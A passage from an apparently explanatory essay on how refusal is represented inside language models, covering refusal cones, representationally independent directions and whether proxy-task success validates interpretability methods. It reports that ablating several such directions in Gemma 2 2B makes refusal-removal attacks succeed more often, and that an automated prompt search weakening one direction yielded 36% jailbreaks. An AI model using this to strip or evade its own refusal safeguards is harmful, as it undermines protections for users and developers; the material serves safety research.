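| Harmless, no edit | 0 | 0 | Answers |
| Harmless, 6 added to a | 6 | 0 | Refuses |
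| Harmless, 6 added to b | 0 | 6 | Refuses |

Removing either a or b ends refusal, and adding either one produces it. Someone who tested only a might therefore call it the refusal feature, without learning that b passes the same tests. If the threshold were 4 instead of 6, either feature could still produce refusal, but neither would be necessary, because removing just one would leave a score of 5 and the model would still refuse. LOCA's small sets of patches raise the same question.

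Wollschläger et al. found that refusal has many such alternatives in real models. They used gradient descent to train directions to produce the same effects that Arditi et al. had used as selection criteria, rather than computing directions from differences in average activations. The trained directions reduced TruthfulQA performance by about 40% less than the usual difference of averages did.

They then looked for whole regions of such directions. Starting from perpendicular directions b₁, …, bₙ, a cone consists of every combination

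r = λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ negative and at least one positive.

The cone excludes negative values because moving backwards along a refusal direction would weaken refusal. In a two-dimensional cone, the directions fill the quarter-plane between b₁ and b₂. Wollschläger et al. trained cones of increasing dimension in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models and sampled 256 directions from each cone. They report cones with up to five dimensions in every model tested. The weakest sampled directions became much less effective as the number of dimensions grew, especially in smaller models, so directions in the larger cones differ in how well they control refusal.

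Even a two-dimensional cone contains infinitely many directions, so a successful test of one can't show that it is the only direction that controls refusal. But these directions may all act through the same mechanism. In the example with a and b, every direction that raises both features raises the same refusal score.

### Why perpendicular directions can interfere

One might expect perpendicular directions to act independently, since removing one leaves the projection onto the other unchanged. If r·v = 0, then

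r·(h − (v·h)v) = r·h.

This holds only at the point of the edit. Suppose the next layer adds half of the projection onto v to the projection onto r. An activation with projections of 4 onto v and 1 onto r would leave that layer with a projection of 1 + 2 = 3 onto r. If a researcher removes v before that layer, the projection onto r stays at 1 instead of rising to 3. The edit has changed the later projection onto r, even though the two directions are perpendicular.

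Wollschläger et al. observed this kind of interference in Gemma 2 2B. They trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the one obtained from average activations. Ablating either direction reduced how strongly the other appeared in later layers. They therefore propose a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one doesn't change the other's cosine similarity with the activations in any of the layers considered.

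They added a penalty for violations to the training and found several refusal directions that approximately met this condition and still worked much better than random ones. Each new direction tended to be less effective than those before it. In Gemma 2 2B, the attack succeeded steadily more often as they ablated more of these directions together, and with four it succeeded more often than when they ablated the usual direction. Ablating several of the usual directions from different layers did not produce a similar improvement.

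Wollschläger et al. conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal. There is good evidence for several separate contributions, but they could still converge later in the computation. In the example with a and b, neither feature affects the other, and removing both lowers the score more than removing one, yet both act through the same score. The training also penalised interference only at the last token position. All the directions were trained on the same target answers, which the researchers acknowledge may have limited how different the mechanisms could be.

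An automated search also found text that weakened one of the independent directions in the activations, and 36% of the resulting prompts succeeded as jailbreaks. This shows that prompts can affect the direction. But the search optimized for compliance as well as for weakening the direction, so the result doesn't show that the weakening caused the compliance, or that ordinary jailbreaks work this way.

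### Is success on a proxy task enough?

These distinctions might seem unnecessary if an edit works. According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues (2025) argue for a pragmatic standard: researchers should choose proxy tasks where success would bring them closer to their ultimate goal, and judge methods by their performance on those tasks. If the goal is to prevent harmful compliance, the proxy might be to stop a varied set of known jailbreaks without making the model less useful. A direction that achieved this would count as progress, whether or not it was the model's only refusal direction.

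The pragmatic standard has a clear advantage over judging a method by internal scores, because a jailbreak that still succeeds is harder to explain away. A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations accurately without finding the variables that the model uses, and automated descriptions of its features can score well even on random structure.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is informative only if it depends on something that also matters outside the proxy. They cite edits to models' factual knowledge that stopped working when researchers rephrased the question, and probes built on sparse autoencoders that failed on new kinds of data. Suppose a direction prevents every jailbreak in an English test set. It might act on a refusal signal that all languages share, or on one that only English prompts produce. The test results would be the same, but the defence would work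 in Thai only in the first case. Unlike the test score alone, a causal claim that specifies the route by which the direction acts, and the backgrounds in which that route operates, lets us predict where the defence will carry over.

A pragmatist can answer that the test set was badly chosen and should have included Thai. More generally, researchers can test how well a direction transfers without first deciding what it represents. Causal claims depend on such tests too. The evidence that the refusal direction is stable across languages comes from trying it in 14 of them, and its effect in any other language is still a prediction. The mathematical guarantees that Joshi and colleagues hope for depend on assumptions about how concepts vary in the data, and those assumptions may not hold for a deployed model.

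The pragmatist's case is particularly strong on uniqueness. A developer who wants to strengthen refusal can use any direction in a cone that does so reliably, without knowing whether there are others. Joshi and colleagues partly agree, suggesting that steering may require only the right subspace, whereas editing a particular piece of knowledge requires identifying individual components. But if a defence works by monitoring or protecting one direction, it matters a great deal whether others exist, because an attack might use one of them.

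Stability is harder for the pragmatist to set aside, because attackers choose their prompts after the developer has finished testing, and a varied set of old jailbreaks is not a random sample of future ones. The pragmatist's best response is to have people try to break the defended model as one of the proxy tasks. If they succeed with a persona that leaves the protected feature unchanged, the developer learns that the defence has failed. But the developer still has to find out whether the persona's effect passes through that feature to know whether strengthening it would help.
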